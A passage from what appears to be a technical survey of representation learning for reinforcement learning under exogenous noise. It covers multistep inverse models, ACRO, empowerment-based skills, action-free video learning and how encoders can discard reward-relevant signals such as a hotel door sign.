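Each object multiplies the number of states by ten and the number of images needed per state by slightly more than ten. A less conservative algorithm could be much faster, as AC-State was in the mazes, but with ten objects, even visiting each state once would take more than 600 years.

People avoid this problem because they know that picking up a cup usually works the same way wherever the plate is. ExoRL receives the variables separately but doesn't use this kind of knowledge. It has one state for each combination of the variables the agent can influence.

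Algorithms for factored MDPs do use it, by assuming that each variable depends on only a few others. But Efroni and colleagues explain that these algorithms don't work directly with the exogenous noise ExoRL allows, where one exogenous variable may depend on all the others. The amount of data the algorithms need would then grow exponentially with the total number of variables, including those that have nothing to do with the agent's actions.

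## Learning from recorded data and from video

The algorithms in the last four sections learn while the agent acts, which is slow and can be dangerous with a car or a robot. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed set of recordings, so engineers can test the finished policy before it controls anything. But the guarantees for multistep inverse models depend on how the recorded agent chose its actions, and engineers can't change that once the recordings are made.

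### ACRO

*Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* (Islam, Tomar et al., 2023) applies multistep inverse models to recorded images and actions. Its method, ACRO (Agent-Centric Representations for Offline-RL), trains an encoder to predict the first action between two observations up to 15 steps apart, as AC-State does. Unlike AC-State, ACRO has no bottleneck and outputs 256 numbers instead of a label, so it can represent continuous movement. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train a policy on its output with TD3+BC, an offline algorithm that favours actions with high estimated value but penalises departures from the recorded ones.

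Without a bottleneck, the objective does not force the representation to discard noise, but in practice training removed much of it. Images reconstructed from ACRO's representation of a running cheetah showed the pose of its body, with most of the background gone.

Exogenous noise left in a representation can be especially harmful in offline learning. Many offline algorithms estimate a state's value by repeatedly adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state. The proofs that this works usually require Bellman completeness, which means that the representation can express the result of every such update. Islam and colleagues prove that the endogenous state has this property if the reward depends only on that state. They also show that an encoder may lack the property if it keeps some of the noise.

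Their example has two bits of noise, which we can picture as a lamp and a switch. The switch never moves, and the lamp changes at every step if the switch is on. Suppose the encoder records only the lamp, and the current estimate gives a lit lamp the value 1 and an unlit lamp the value 0. After the update, a lit lamp should have the value 0 if the switch is on and 1 if it is off, but the encoder can't distinguish these cases. An encoder that kept both bits or dropped both would avoid the problem, so removing half of the noise can be worse for this condition than removing none.

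### How ACRO compares with other encoders

The main tests use three simulated bodies: a running cheetah, a walking figure and a humanoid. The recordings come from agents of different skill, from partly trained to expert. Islam and colleagues added noise at three levels of difficulty:

| Level | What the images contain besides the agent |
|---|---|
| Easy | nothing, or one fixed background image |
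| Medium | an image in the corner or at the side that changes with each episode, or one fixed background video |
| Hard | a background image or video that changes with each episode, or the views of eight other agents acting at random |

They compared ACRO with a one-step inverse model and four methods that don't predict actions. HOMER and DRIML use contrastive learning over time. CURL learns to match altered copies of the same image, and DrQ trains its encoder through the value estimates, using randomly shifted images. These are the average scores over 12 datasets without any added noise:

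| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| ACRO | 415.8 |
| DrQ | 363.9 |
| HOMER | 327.4 |
| CURL | 299.7 |
| One-step inverse model | 288.4 |
| DRIML | 270.0 |

ACRO had the best score on 11 of the 12 datasets. The background was blank, so its lead on these datasets can't come from ignoring distractions. Predicting actions may simply make the network focus on the agent's body. ACRO also stayed ahead at the medium and hard levels, where the other methods' results varied a lot with the kind of noise. Most methods, including ACRO, did worse in the hardest condition, where the background video changed with each episode.

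A further comparison varied ACRO itself, with five training runs for each entry:

| Version | Random recordings | Mixed recordings from training | Expert recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRO | 82.9 | 228.8 | 525.8 |
| Gap of one step only | 94.7 | 241.0 | 187.5 |
| Current image only | 0.5 | 229.4 | 496.8 |
| ACRO with the gap k as an input | 43.1 | 251.8 | 302.2 |

Longer gaps made a large difference only with expert recordings. But on those recordings, behaviour cloning, which predicts the action from the current observation alone, did about as well as ACRO, given that both scores varied by roughly 90 to 100 points between runs. Islam and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent if one fixed, deterministic policy that ignores the noise produced all the data, because the current state then determines the action. The table therefore doesn't show that comparing distant observations is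 always valuable, though every version except ACRO did poorly on at least one kind of data.

The last row doesn't fit the theory well. AC-State supplies k to keep a blinking lamp out of the representation, but in this experiment supplying k usually didn't help, and it lowered the expert score by more than 200 points. Islam and colleagues call the effect inconsistent and leave k out.

A more basic problem is that an expert's actions may vary too little to distinguish states. If an expert always walks right in the five-cell corridor, the action can be predicted perfectly even if the encoder gives every cell the same label. Such an encoder would be useless for any task that requires stopping in cell 3. ACRO is less likely to merge the cells because it has no bottleneck, but its objective doesn't prevent this.

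Islam and colleagues compared ACRO with AC-State's objective, including its bottleneck, in four Atari games with an unrelated picture beside the screen. The scores in Breakout were 20.6 for ACRO, 19.4 for AC-State and 3.8 for a one-step model. In Seaquest they were 972, 985 and 274. The gap between the one-step and multistep models was much smaller in Pong, and in Qbert the one-step model beat AC-State. The bottleneck therefore seems to matter less than the theory suggests, at least for this kind of noise.

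Another experiment tested whether ACRO keeps objects that the agent can move. In a small grid, the agent could push or pull a block that had no effect on the agent's movement. After training on 500,000 samples, a probe found the block's position at least 99.6% of the time and the agent's at least 94.5% of the time. On an eight-by-eight grid, it found the noise only about 1.6% of the time, the same as guessing among 64 cells. The block's movement shows which way the agent went, so recording the block's position helps the model predict the agent's actions.

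### When the recorded actions depend on the noise

The proof that ACRO can ignore noise assumes an endogenous policy, as AC-State's proof does. A fixed dataset may not meet this condition. Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, defend the assumption for recordings of people. They argue that a person playing a game is unlikely to turn left just because leaves are moving in the background.

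It is reasonable to assume that whoever collected the data ignored the leaves, but some recordings are produced by programs. In several of Islam and colleagues' datasets, the agent that collected the data could see the distracting images or videos, so it may not have ignored them. ACRO still did well on these datasets. Either the agent had learned to ignore the distractions or a mild dependence on them does little harm, and we can't tell which from the experiments.

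As an example of a stronger dependence, suppose a lamp shows red or green at random at every step, with equal probability. The recorded agent goes left on red and right on green nine times out of ten. Anyone who sees only the lamp can predict the action with 90% accuracy.

The lamp helps the encoder only when the agent's positions leave the first action uncertain. If the agent moves from cell 3 of the corridor to cell 2 in one step, it must have gone left, and the lamp adds nothing. If it is back in cell 3 after two steps, it may have gone left and then right, or right and then left. Without the lamp, the best prediction gives each first action a probability of one half, with an average loss of 0.69. With the lamp's colour at the start, the prediction is right 90% of the time and the loss falls to 0.33.

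The best encoder therefore keeps information about the lamp, and more data from the same agent only strengthens the pattern. A bottleneck doesn't solve the problem either, because that information now improves the action prediction enough to be kept. Longer gaps help an encoder distinguish places, but they also leave more uncertainty about the first action, which makes noise more useful for predicting it.

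Bastankhah and colleagues tested this with AC-State's published code, adapted to a two-dimensional maze with one dimension of random noise. The recorded action was a weighted sum of a movement towards a fixed goal and a push in a fixed direction whose strength depended on the noise. They compared how much the representation changed with the noise and with the agent's position. When the policy was 95% noise-invariant, the representation encoded little of the noise. At 60% it encoded more, and at 20% more still.

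The result agrees with the calculation, but the test is severe. The actions depended only on the agent's position and the noise, so the recordings contained none of the independent random choices that AC-State's theory relies on. A dataset that mixed such choices with some dependence on noise would be a better test of how much dependence an encoder can tolerate.

AC-State can avoid the problem by collecting its own data while it learns, as it did in the maze with reset actions. Bastankhah and colleagues point out that it plans over a finite list of states, 120 in the published code, and doesn't easily extend to continuous worlds.

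### Empowerment

Bastankhah and colleagues propose to let the learning objective choose the data. Their agent learns a set of skills, each of which is a policy with its own number or code z. It tries to make its skills as easy as possible to recognise from their outcomes. The empowerment of a starting state s₀ is

max I(Z; S⁺ | s₀)

where S⁺ is a future state and the maximum is over how often the agent uses each possible skill. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much the outcome reveals about the skill.

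For example, an agent that starts in cell 3 of the corridor and takes two steps can end in cell 1, 3 or 5. If it has one skill for each outcome and uses them equally often, the final cell identifies the skill exactly and conveys log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Two paths lead back to cell 3, but using both doesn't help. If all four paths are equally likely, the final cell conveys only 1.5 bits.

Reacting to a lamp wouldn't help either. A skill could go left twice if the lamp is red and right twice if it is green, but the agent can still end up in only three cells, so its final cell gives at most 1.58 bits of information about the skill.

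The general theorem says that at least one best set of skills ignores the irrelevant noise. Its proof has three steps:

1. No skill can influence the noise, so the final noise alone reveals nothing about which skill the agent used.
2. If some skills react to the noise, pick the final noise value for which the agent's position reveals most about the skill. Replace each skill with one that acts as if the noise were heading for that value, without looking at the real noise. Since the noise doesn't affect movement, the new skills should be at least as recognisable as the old ones.
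3. The new skills may depend on how much time has passed. A standard result about Markov decision processes provides skills that don't, with the same long-run mix of positions.

The proof also assumes that the final noise and the final position are independent given the skill. This can fail if the noise indicates how much time has passed, because the outcome is observed at a random time, so the noise and the position both depend on how long the agent has been moving.

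The theorem allows for other, equally good skills that react to the noise. Bastankhah and colleagues rule these out with a minimality condition. Among policies that lead to the same future states equally often, the agent must choose one whose actions reveal as little as possible about the state. A similar condition requires the encoder to give two states the same representation exactly when they provide the same evidence about the skill. The noise must also be able to change from any value to any other, eventually if not directly, which excludes noise such as the fixed colour of a parked bicycle.

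These conditions yield two representations that ignore the noise. The forward representation describes a starting state by what the agent can do from there, and the backward representation describes an outcome by how the agent could have reached it. For example, if other people lock a door and the agent finds it locked half the time, regardless of how the agent got there, the locked and unlocked cases have the same backward representation. Their forward representations differ because an unlocked door gives the agent more options.

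### What empowerment can miss

Even the two representations together can lose something that affects control. In Bastankhah and colleagues' counterexample, the agent arrives in state H or state K with the same probabilities whatever it does, so the backward representations agree. It then has three actions:

| Action | Result from H | Result from K |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | J | J |
| a₂ | L | L |
| a₀ | J with probability 0.2, otherwise L | J or L with equal probability |

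The outcomes of a₁ and a₂ identify the action perfectly, and including a₀ would only make the action harder to identify. A policy that maximizes empowerment therefore never takes a₀, so nothing in the data distinguishes H from K. The encoder merges H and K even though a₀ has different effects in them.

This loss is mild. If the reward depends only on where the agent ends up, at least one of a₁ and a₂ is always as good as a₀, so the agent can ignore a₀ without losing reward. The merger matters if the reward penalizes the other actions much more than a₀, or if someone wants an accurate model of what every action does.

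Bastankhah and colleagues prove that nothing relevant to control is lost under two stronger conditions. The relevant part of the state must move deterministically, and any two of its states must be reachable from a common state in exactly n steps, with the same n for every pair. The corridor meets the second condition with n = 4, because the agent can reach any cell from cell 1 in exactly four steps by pushing against the wall first. Periodic worlds don't meet it, for the same reason that AC-State fails in them. The lockable door doesn't meet the first condition, because its movement isn't deterministic.

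In the experiments, they added noise that was correlated over time to three simulated environments:

| Environment | Original observation | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, a point moving through a maze | 2 numbers | 5 numbers |
| Ant, a four-legged walker | 29 numbers | 10 numbers |
| Kitchen, a scene with a robot arm | image of 64 × 64 pixels in colour | 10 × 10 pixels in colour |

They used METRA, an existing algorithm for learning skills. To measure what the representation contained, they varied one dimension of the observation at a time and held the others fixed. In all three environments, the representation's variance was at least about 1,000 times larger when they varied a relevant dimension than when they varied a noise dimension. In PointMaze, a linear model could recover the point's coordinates almost perfectly from the representation, so training had not removed the noise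 by discarding everything.

METRA's representation still excluded the noise when Bastankhah and colleagues enlarged the policy network from two layers to five and used eight layers for the network that identifies skills. Larger networks could have stored the noise, because METRA has no explicit penalty to enforce minimality.

They also trained agents to maximise a reward using the frozen representation. These agents did substantially better than agents that received the raw, noisy observation. The raw observation is a fairly easy baseline to beat because none of its noise has been removed, and the comparison doesn't show whether empowerment beats ACRO or AC-State on the same tasks. The noise also occupied its own part of each observation, so the experiments didn't test noise that hides part of the robot, as a passer-by can.

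Empowerment solves the problem of noise-dependent data only for an agent that can collect new data. It can't repair a dataset that already exists.

### Video without action labels

Most existing recordings don't include actions. People have posted many hours of video game footage online, but the videos rarely show which keys the players pressed. An inverse model is trained to predict actions, so it can't be trained on recordings that lack them.

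Misra and colleagues analysed what an encoder can learn from such video if it is then frozen and an agent learns a task with it. If any noise is independent from one frame to the next, the outlook is good. They prove that two methods recover the latent state from a polynomial number of videos. One predicts a later frame from an earlier one, and the other is contrastive learning. Independent noise helps with neither task, so only the agent's state links the frames. The proof requires that:

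- the videos cover every state the agent can reach;
- the recorded policies ignore noise;
- different states lead to recognisably different futures.

Noise that is correlated over time changes the result completely. Their example is an image of N × N identical mazes, each with its own moving agent. Whoever later uses the encoder will control only one of these agents. Recorded actions would show which one, as they did in AC-State's test with nine mazes. The video alone doesn't, so the encoder has to store every agent's position, because any of them could be the one the user controls.

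By the theorem, if the encoder has at most 2^(1/(4ε) − 1) labels, there is a world in which the final policy falls short of the best possible reward by more than ε, however much video the encoder learned from and however long the agent practises afterwards. For ε = 0.01, the limit is 2²⁴, or about 17 million labels, and halving ε roughly squares it. Yet an algorithm that sees the actions can learn the same world from a polynomial number of episodes.

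The bound limits the number of labels, so it matters less for encoders that output a list of numbers. The agents in nine mazes can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, but a list of nine positions describes any arrangement. An agent with such a list could learn with a little practice which entry responds to its actions. The theorem still rules out an encoder that, using video alone, removes the noise in every such world.

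Misra and colleagues point out that the bound also applies to methods that infer "latent actions" from changes between frames, because those changes may come from the noise. They expect learning from video to work better where the agent's state predicts the next frame better than anything else of the same size. In a first-person game, for example, the player's movement changes almost the entire picture.

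Their experiments used a grid of 12 by 12 cells and two shooting games, with ten coloured diamonds moving across the image as noise. Both frame prediction and contrastive learning produced useful encoders without the diamonds. When the diamonds were added, contrastive learning failed completely, probably because the moving diamonds alone are enough to tell whether two frames belong together. Frame prediction still worked, but much less well in the grid, and larger diamonds made its results worse. ACRO, which had access to the actions, continued to do well.

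### Comparing two agents

*Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) shows that video is enough if it records two agents that behave differently in the same environment. The things the agents control then move differently in the two sets of videos, while the noise behaves the same in both.

A case with one decision shows how this works. From the same starting point, each agent goes to the left or the right room. Agent A goes left 80% of the time and agent B 30% of the time, and there are equally many videos of each:

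| Room in the image | Share of A's videos | Share of B's videos | Probability that the image is from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Right | 20% | 70% | 22% |

A classifier trained to guess which agent's videos an image of a room came from does best by answering "A" for the left room and "B" for the right room, which is correct 75% of the time. The ducks outside the window don't help, because they are equally common in both sets of videos. The best classifier is therefore a perfect encoder of the room, and training it requires no recorded actions or room labels.

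The signal is stronger when the agents differ more. If the classifier gets the room wrong in 10% of images, its accuracy falls from 75% to 70%, which is easy to detect. If A went left 52% of the time and B 50%, the same mistakes would lower its accuracy from 51% to 50.8%, which takes far more data to detect. With limited data, a flexible network can also memorise which images happened to be in which set.

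Levine and colleagues extend the idea to longer videos with an algorithm called CRAFT (Comparison-based Representations from Action-Free Trajectories). It groups pairs of consecutive images by how likely each agent was to produce them. The amount of data it needs depends on the controllable states, how well the videos cover them, and the logarithm of the number of possible encoders, but not directly on the amount of noise. They describe CRAFT as the first algorithm with such a guarantee for this setting.

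In any state from which an agent can move to either of two next states, the odds of choosing one over the other must differ between the two agents by a factor of at least e^α, where α is a positive number known in advance. In the example, A's odds of going left are 4 to 1 and B's are 3 to 7, a factor of about 9.3, so α can be as large as 2.2. The condition is strict, since two people who differ in most of their habits would violate it if they handled one junction in the same way.

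CRAFT also needs deterministic endogenous dynamics, the same endogenous state at the start of every video, and enough examples of every possible transition from both agents. Like ACRO, it assumes that the agents ignored the noise. The noise must also follow the same pattern in both sets of videos. If someone filmed one agent in the morning and the other at night, the classifier could tell them apart by the light alone, without using the rooms. Levine and colleagues have tested CRAFT only on a toy problem, so it is not yet clear how closely real videos have to meet these conditions.

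## When the reward depends on something the agent cannot affect

An exact encoder for an Ex-BMDP discards information about a hotel's "do not disturb" signs and the weather outside if the agent cannot affect them. Whether losing this information does harm depends on the reward.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Let V_h(s, e) be the highest expected total reward that an agent can collect in its last h steps. In an Ex-BMDP,

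V_h(s, e) = max_a [R(s, e, a) + Σ_{s', e'} T(s' | s, a) · T_e(e' | e) · V_{h−1}(s', e')]

Suppose the reward is a sum, R₁(s, a) + R₂(e). For example, the robot might earn points for clean rooms plus a bonus on sunny days. Suppose also that the value with h − 1 steps left is a sum of the same kind, U_{h−1}(s') + W_{h−1}(e'). The equation then becomes

V_h(s, e) = max_a [R₁(s, a) + Σ_{s'} T(s' | s, a) · U_{h−1}(s')] + R₂(e) + Σ_{e'} T_e(e' | e) · W_{h−1}(e')

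The action appears only inside the brackets, which don't contain e, so the best action depends on s alone. V_h is again the sum of a term that depends only on s and a term that depends only on e. With no steps left, the value is zero, which also has this form, so the result holds for any number of steps. A reward that doesn't depend on e is the special case in which R₂ is zero.

Dietterich and colleagues proved a broader version in 2018 for their looser exogenous MDP, where R₁ may also depend on the exogenous variables. They showed that any policy that is optimal without R₂ is still optimal with it. This justifies discarding an exogenous reward, but discarding an exogenous variable also requires the stricter transition rule of the Ex-BMDP and an R₁ that doesn't depend on e.

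Removing R₂ can also speed up learning. Dietterich and colleagues consider how many trials it takes to estimate a policy's total reward. Their bound is proportional to the variance of that total, and removing R₂ lowers it exactly when

Var(exogenous total) > −2 · Cov(exogenous total, endogenous total)

If the points for cleaning have variance 1, the sunshine bonus has variance 9, and the two are uncorrelated, dropping the bonus cuts the bound by a factor of ten. In an Ex-BMDP, an endogenous policy keeps s and e independent, so the covariance is zero and removing a bonus that varies always lowers the bound.

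### A sign on a hotel door

A reward splits into R₁ and R₂ exactly when changing e never alters the difference in reward between two choices. Suppose a robot at a hotel door can clean the room or wait. Cleaning earns 1 if there is no "do not disturb" sign and −3 if there is one, and waiting earns 0. The sign changes the difference between cleaning and waiting from 1 to −3, so this reward doesn't split.

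A robot that can't see the signs has to treat all doors alike. If a share p of the doors have signs, cleaning every room earns (1 − p) − 3p = 1 − 4p per door on average, so it should clean if p is below 25% and wait if p is above 25%. A robot that sees the signs cleans only the rooms without one and earns 1 − p per door on average.

| Doors with a sign | Always clean | Best blind policy | Sighted policy |
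|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The loss can be much larger if the share of doors with signs changes after training. Suppose engineers train the blind robot in a hotel where 10% of doors have signs, then move it to one where half do. In the first hotel it learns to always clean, and its average of 0.6 gives them little reason to suspect a problem. In the second, the same policy earns −1. The sighted robot's average also falls, from 0.9 to 0.5, but only because there are fewer rooms to clean. Further training would teach the blind robot to wait, which would raise its average to 0, still below the sighted robot's 0.5.

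More generally, an agent that sees only s can do no better than maximise the average reward

R̄(s, a) = Σ_e P(e) · R(s, e, a)

where P(e) is how often each exogenous state occurs at that step. Its policy therefore depends on how common the signs were in training, even though the robot never sees one.

A reward that doesn't split won't always cause a loss. If disturbing a guest only reduced the reward for cleaning from 1 to 0.5, cleaning would be the best choice at every door, and the blind robot would still find the best policy. But if there were time to clean only half the rooms in a shift, a robot that could see the signs could do better by starting with the rooms that have none.

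### Information that no later stage can restore

Let x₁ be an image of a door without a sign and x₂ an image of the same door with one. If the encoder f removes the sign, then f(x₁) = f(x₂), so g(f(x₁)) = g(f(x₂)) for every function g. Here g could be a policy, a learned model of the reward or a safety monitor, provided the representation is its only input. Training g on more data or making it a larger network won't help, because its input is the same for both images.

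In the hotel where 10% of rooms have signs, a reward model trained to minimise squared error predicts 0.6 for cleaning any room. This is 0.4 too low where there is no sign and 3.6 too high where there is one. A monitor meant to stop the robot at doors with signs does no better than stopping it at random. If it stops the robot at 30% of all doors, it will stop it at 30% of the doors with signs on average.

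A record of past representations doesn't help either. In an Ex-BMDP the sign has no effect on s, so even a long history of s contains no information about the sign, provided that the agent's actions didn't depend on it. The empowerment representations that Bastankhah and colleagues propose have the same limitation, because they are also provably invariant to e.

Real encoders are rarely this thorough, so some information about the sign may survive training. But the training objective doesn't reward preserving that information, so a designer can't count on it being there. A safer option is to let the monitor read the original image. The robot could also use its past rewards as an input, because a reward of −3 at room 12 this morning is evidence of a sign that may still be there.

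### Which objectives keep enough for control

*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem for several common training objectives. The paper calls a representation sufficient if any two states it merges have the same optimal value for every action. The optimal value of an action is the expected total reward from taking it and then acting as well as possible.

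*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* writes the objective of inverse models as I(A_t; Z_{t+k} | Z_t), the information that the representation k steps later adds about the current action once the current representation is known. Proposition 3 of the paper states that this objective is not sufficient for all reward functions, and that adding I(R_t; Z_t), which measures how well the representation predicts the current reward, doesn't make it sufficient. The analysis assumes perfect training and data that cover every state, so the failure isn't due to poor training or missing data.

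The proof uses a small deterministic world in which action a₀ leads to the high reward from state s₀, and action a₁ leads to it from state s₁. An encoder can merge s₀ and s₁ without making any action harder to identify from the representations before and after it. But the agent must then choose the same action in both states, so it earns 0.5 instead of 1.0.

A simple catching game has the same structure. A paddle starts in the middle, and a piece of fruit is about to land on the left or the right:

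| Fruit | Paddle moves left | Paddle moves right |
|---|---|---|
| On the left | caught, reward 1 | missed, reward 0 |
| On the right | missed, reward 0 | caught, reward 1 |

The paddle's new position reveals the action, so an inverse model can give both starting states the same label. If the encoder must also predict the current reward, it has to distinguish a catch from a miss after the move. But before the move, the reward is 0 whichever side the fruit is on, so a single label for both starting states still predicts it perfectly. So the encoder records whether the paddle caught the fruit, but not where the fruit was when the agent had to choose.

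Predicting the action from an observation further in the future doesn't solve this. If the agent moved at random when the data was recorded, the fruit's position contains no information about the agent's actions, however many steps separate the two observations.

Rakelly and colleagues tested the theory on the video game *catcher*, in which the agent moves a paddle to catch fruit falling from the top of the screen. They recorded 50,000 transitions with random actions and trained a separate encoder for each objective on 64 × 64 pixel images. The inverse model used consecutive images and had a bottleneck, which they set so that it didn't make action prediction worse. They then froze the encoders and trained agents on their outputs, running each experiment five times.

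Agents that used the inverse model's representation learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower reward. A decoder trained to find the fruit from that representation also made large errors. The researchers then varied the experiment:

- They put ten coloured circles in the background, redrawn at random at every step. The inverse model fell even further behind. Agents that learned directly from the images also did badly, so this version of the game really did require a good representation.
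- They made the circles bounce around the screen, so that the noise was correlated over time. The results were similar.
- They trained agents to reproduce the optimal values, which they had computed from the true positions of the paddle and the fruit. Agents with the inverse representation still played badly, even though their average error in these values was about the same as with better representations.

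Rakelly and colleagues suggest that small errors in a few states can change which action looks best. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that an encoder has kept the information the agent needs.

These experiments cover one simple game and a one-step inverse model, so they don't measure how often the problem occurs elsewhere. Rakelly and colleagues give a more serious example, a self-driving car at a traffic light. The car can't affect the light, and the light doesn't change what the accelerator does, so a representation learned with an inverse model may leave out the light's colour. A policy trained on that representation might drive through a red light.

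"Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives Are Sufficient for Control?" proves that a forward objective, I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t), is sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state. In a game where the agent catches falling fruit, the objective keeps the fruit's current position because it helps to predict the next one. For the same reason, it also keeps irrelevant moving objects, such as ducks in a park. The paper notes an exception when the reward also depends on the action. The objective may then discard a variable that changes at random at every step, even if the reward depends on it, because the variable doesn't help to predict anything. For example, if a robot moves from door to door and can't predict where the next sign will be, the objective may discard the sign's position.

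### Keeping the variable with reward labels

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested a case of this kind. Each image contains a moving background and a patch in one corner that shows a single bit. The bit changes at random, whatever the agent does, and the agent earns 1 if its action matches the bit and 0 otherwise. ("Control-relevant" in the title means relevant to the reward, so the bit corresponds to the hotel sign rather than to a locked door.)

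Pendharkar trained encoders on 20,000 transitions with random actions, then used a linear probe to recover the bit from each representation. Guessing would be right half the time.

| What the encoder was trained with | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next representation | 51% |
| Predicting the next representation from the action as well | 52% |
| Inverse dynamics | 52% |
| Predicting the next representation, plus reward labels | 100% |
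| Reconstructing the image | 100% |

Reconstruction also kept bits that had no effect on the reward, while the encoder trained with reward labels discarded them. That encoder needed few labels. The probe reached 72% when 1% of the transitions had a reward label, 77% with 2%, and 100% with 5% (1,000 transitions). Making the representation larger helped much less. With 1,024 dimensions instead of 128, the encoder in the first row reached only 56%.

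This success doesn't contradict Proposition 3, because Pendharkar's bit affects the immediate reward, which nobody can predict better than chance without it, whereas the fruit's position in the catching game affects only a later reward. The hotel sign resembles Pendharkar's bit if the robot decides at the door what to do. If the robot must decide at the far end of the corridor whether to go to the room, predicting immediate rewards may not be enough to make the encoder keep information about the sign.

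Collecting labels can also cause harm. The robot earns 0 for waiting whether or not there is a sign, so it learns what the sign means only by trying to clean, which sometimes disturbs guests.

The result for inverse dynamics is weaker evidence than it may seem. Neither the background nor the bit responds to the agent, so a random action has no effect on the images, and no encoder could have predicted the action from them. Pendharkar's experiments also all use small artificial environments, and the main comparison has three runs.

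Pendharkar then recorded an agent that usually chose the action matching the bit, with 20% exploration. The inverse model now kept the bit, and the probe reached 100% accuracy. But when Rakelly and colleagues trained on recordings of an optimal *catcher* player, whose moves depended on the fruit, the inverse model could still fail to represent the fruit, and agents that used it played poorly.

The likely explanation is that the images in *catcher* reveal the action. The paddle's movement between two images usually shows which way the player went, so the fruit adds little information. In Pendharkar's environment, the bit is the only clue to the action. Recordings of a robot that respects the signs might therefore not make an encoder keep information about the signs, because a model can identify the action without them if the images show the robot entering a room or staying outside.

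### Exploring without the sign and then learning to read it

An agent can avoid this problem with PPE by ignoring the sign while it explores and using it when it acts. Efroni and colleagues recommend an existing method, policy search by dynamic programming (PSDP), for rewards that depend on the exogenous state. Like HOMER, PSDP works backwards from the last step. It uses PPE's policy cover to reach step h, tries random actions there and follows the rules it has already learned for the later steps. It then chooses the rule mapping images to actions that has the highest estimated reward from step h onwards.

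PSDP estimates a candidate rule's reward from the episodes in which the random action matched the rule's choice. It multiplies the rewards in those episodes by the number of possible actions to make up for the episodes it leaves out.

The rule's input is the original image rather than PPE's label, so it can respond to the sign. In the hotel, PPE's path to room 12 takes the robot there whether or not there is a sign. If half the doors have signs, about half the recorded images of that door show one. Cleaning earned −3 when there was a sign and 1 when there wasn't, so PSDP learns to clean only when there is no sign, and the robot earns 0.5 per door on average.

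PPE's cover doesn't need a separate path for each combination of room and sign. Write P_best(s | e) for the probability that the best policy is in state s at step h when the exogenous state is e, since that policy may react to e. Write P_cover(s) for the probability that a random path from the cover leads to s. The best policy encounters the combination (s, e) more often than the cover by a factor of

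[P(e) · P_best(s | e)] / [P(e) · P_cover(s)] = P_best(s | e) / P_cover(s)

No policy can influence the exogenous state, so P(e) is the same in both cases and cancels. If the endogenous dynamics are deterministic, at least one of the cover's paths is certain to reach s. There are at most S paths, so P_cover(s) is at least 1/S and the ratio is at most S. Every situation the best policy encounters therefore appears in the training data at least 1/S as often, however many exogenous states there are.

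The calculation requires s and e to be independent when the agent reaches step h, and they are independent after any fixed path. The learned rules may depend on the sign, but the agent follows them only after it reaches step h.

Given the cover, PSDP needs a number of episodes of order

S² · A · H⁴ · ln(|Π| · H / δ) / ε²

where Π is the set of rules it can choose from. The number of exogenous states doesn't appear, but Π has to contain rules that can recognise a sign in an image. This means that PPE's noise filtering no longer helps at this stage. The network that learns the final policy has to pick out the sign from everything else in the image, with only the reward to guide it.

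Efroni and colleagues also describe a less demanding method, value iteration, which plans on PPE's map of the endogenous states. For each state and action on the map, it estimates the reward by averaging over episodes. If half the doors have signs, its estimate for cleaning room 12 approaches −1, so the plan is to wait. If 10% have signs, the estimate approaches 0.6, so the plan is to clean. More data makes these averages more accurate, but the resulting policy is still the best blind policy in the table above. Efroni and colleagues therefore recommend value iteration only if the reward depends on the endogenous state alone.

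Under PSDP's guarantee, the learned policy can fall short of the best one by up to ε + H³u, where u measures how far the endogenous dynamics are from deterministic. In the earlier sidewalk example, with 20 positions and 40 steps, PPE allows u to be as large as 1/3,200, which makes the second term 20. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, so the highest possible total is 40, and the second term alone allows a loss of half of that. If the endogenous dynamics are fully deterministic, the second term disappears.

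The guarantee also covers only average reward at the frequencies seen in training. If one door in 1,000 has a sign, a robot that always cleans earns on average only 0.003 less per door than one that can see the signs. With one door per episode and ε = 0.01, PSDP could return a policy that ignores every sign and still meet its guarantee. Moving this robot to a hotel with many signs would cause the same problem as before, although further training on images could now correct it.

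Efroni and colleagues didn't test PSDP with an exogenous reward in their experiments. In their combination lock, the reward depends only on the endogenous state, so they used value iteration. In the grid world, the agent planned with the learned map. Their case for using PSDP with exogenous rewards therefore rests on the proof.

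## People and other agents in the agent's view

The "do not disturb" sign is a simple stand-in for what a person wants. People in the picture can also react to a robot or get in its way. The Ex-BMDP sorts variables by whether actions change them and whether they change what actions do. It has no special category for people, so some features of a person can be endogenous and others exogenous.

Suppose a delivery robot drives along a hospital corridor and trains a multistep inverse encoder on its camera images. It may meet people in five different situations:

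| Person | Example | What happens to the person's state |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to the robot | a nurse who looks up when it beeps | the encoder keeps the reaction |
| Blocks the way | a visitor standing in the corridor | the encoder keeps the obstruction |
| Has wishes that matter, but neither reacts nor blocks | a nurse behind a window who points to the ward that needs the next delivery | the encoder removes it |
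| Reacts only to rare or untried actions, or much later | a patient who would fall if the robot bumped into him | it belongs in the representation, but the data may not show it |
| Suffers harm that the camera doesn't show | a patient whom the robot wakes in the next room | no encoder of these images can recover it |

### A nurse who looks up

Suppose the robot beeps or stays silent with equal probability at each step, and a light on its body shows whether its last action was a beep. The nurse looks up at a beep and looks down again after two silent steps. These are the possible scenes after two actions:

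| First action | Second action | Light | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | off | looking down |
| beep | silent | off | looking up |
| silent | beep | on | looking up |
| beep | beep | on | looking up |

A one-step inverse model can always identify the last action from the light, so it doesn't need information about the nurse. The light carries no information about the earlier action, so a two-step model without the nurse does no better than chance, with an average loss of 0.69. If the representation includes her gaze, the model can identify the earlier action whenever the light is off, and the loss falls to 0.35. Longer gaps can therefore make an encoder keep a person's reaction to an action that the robot's own body no longer shows.

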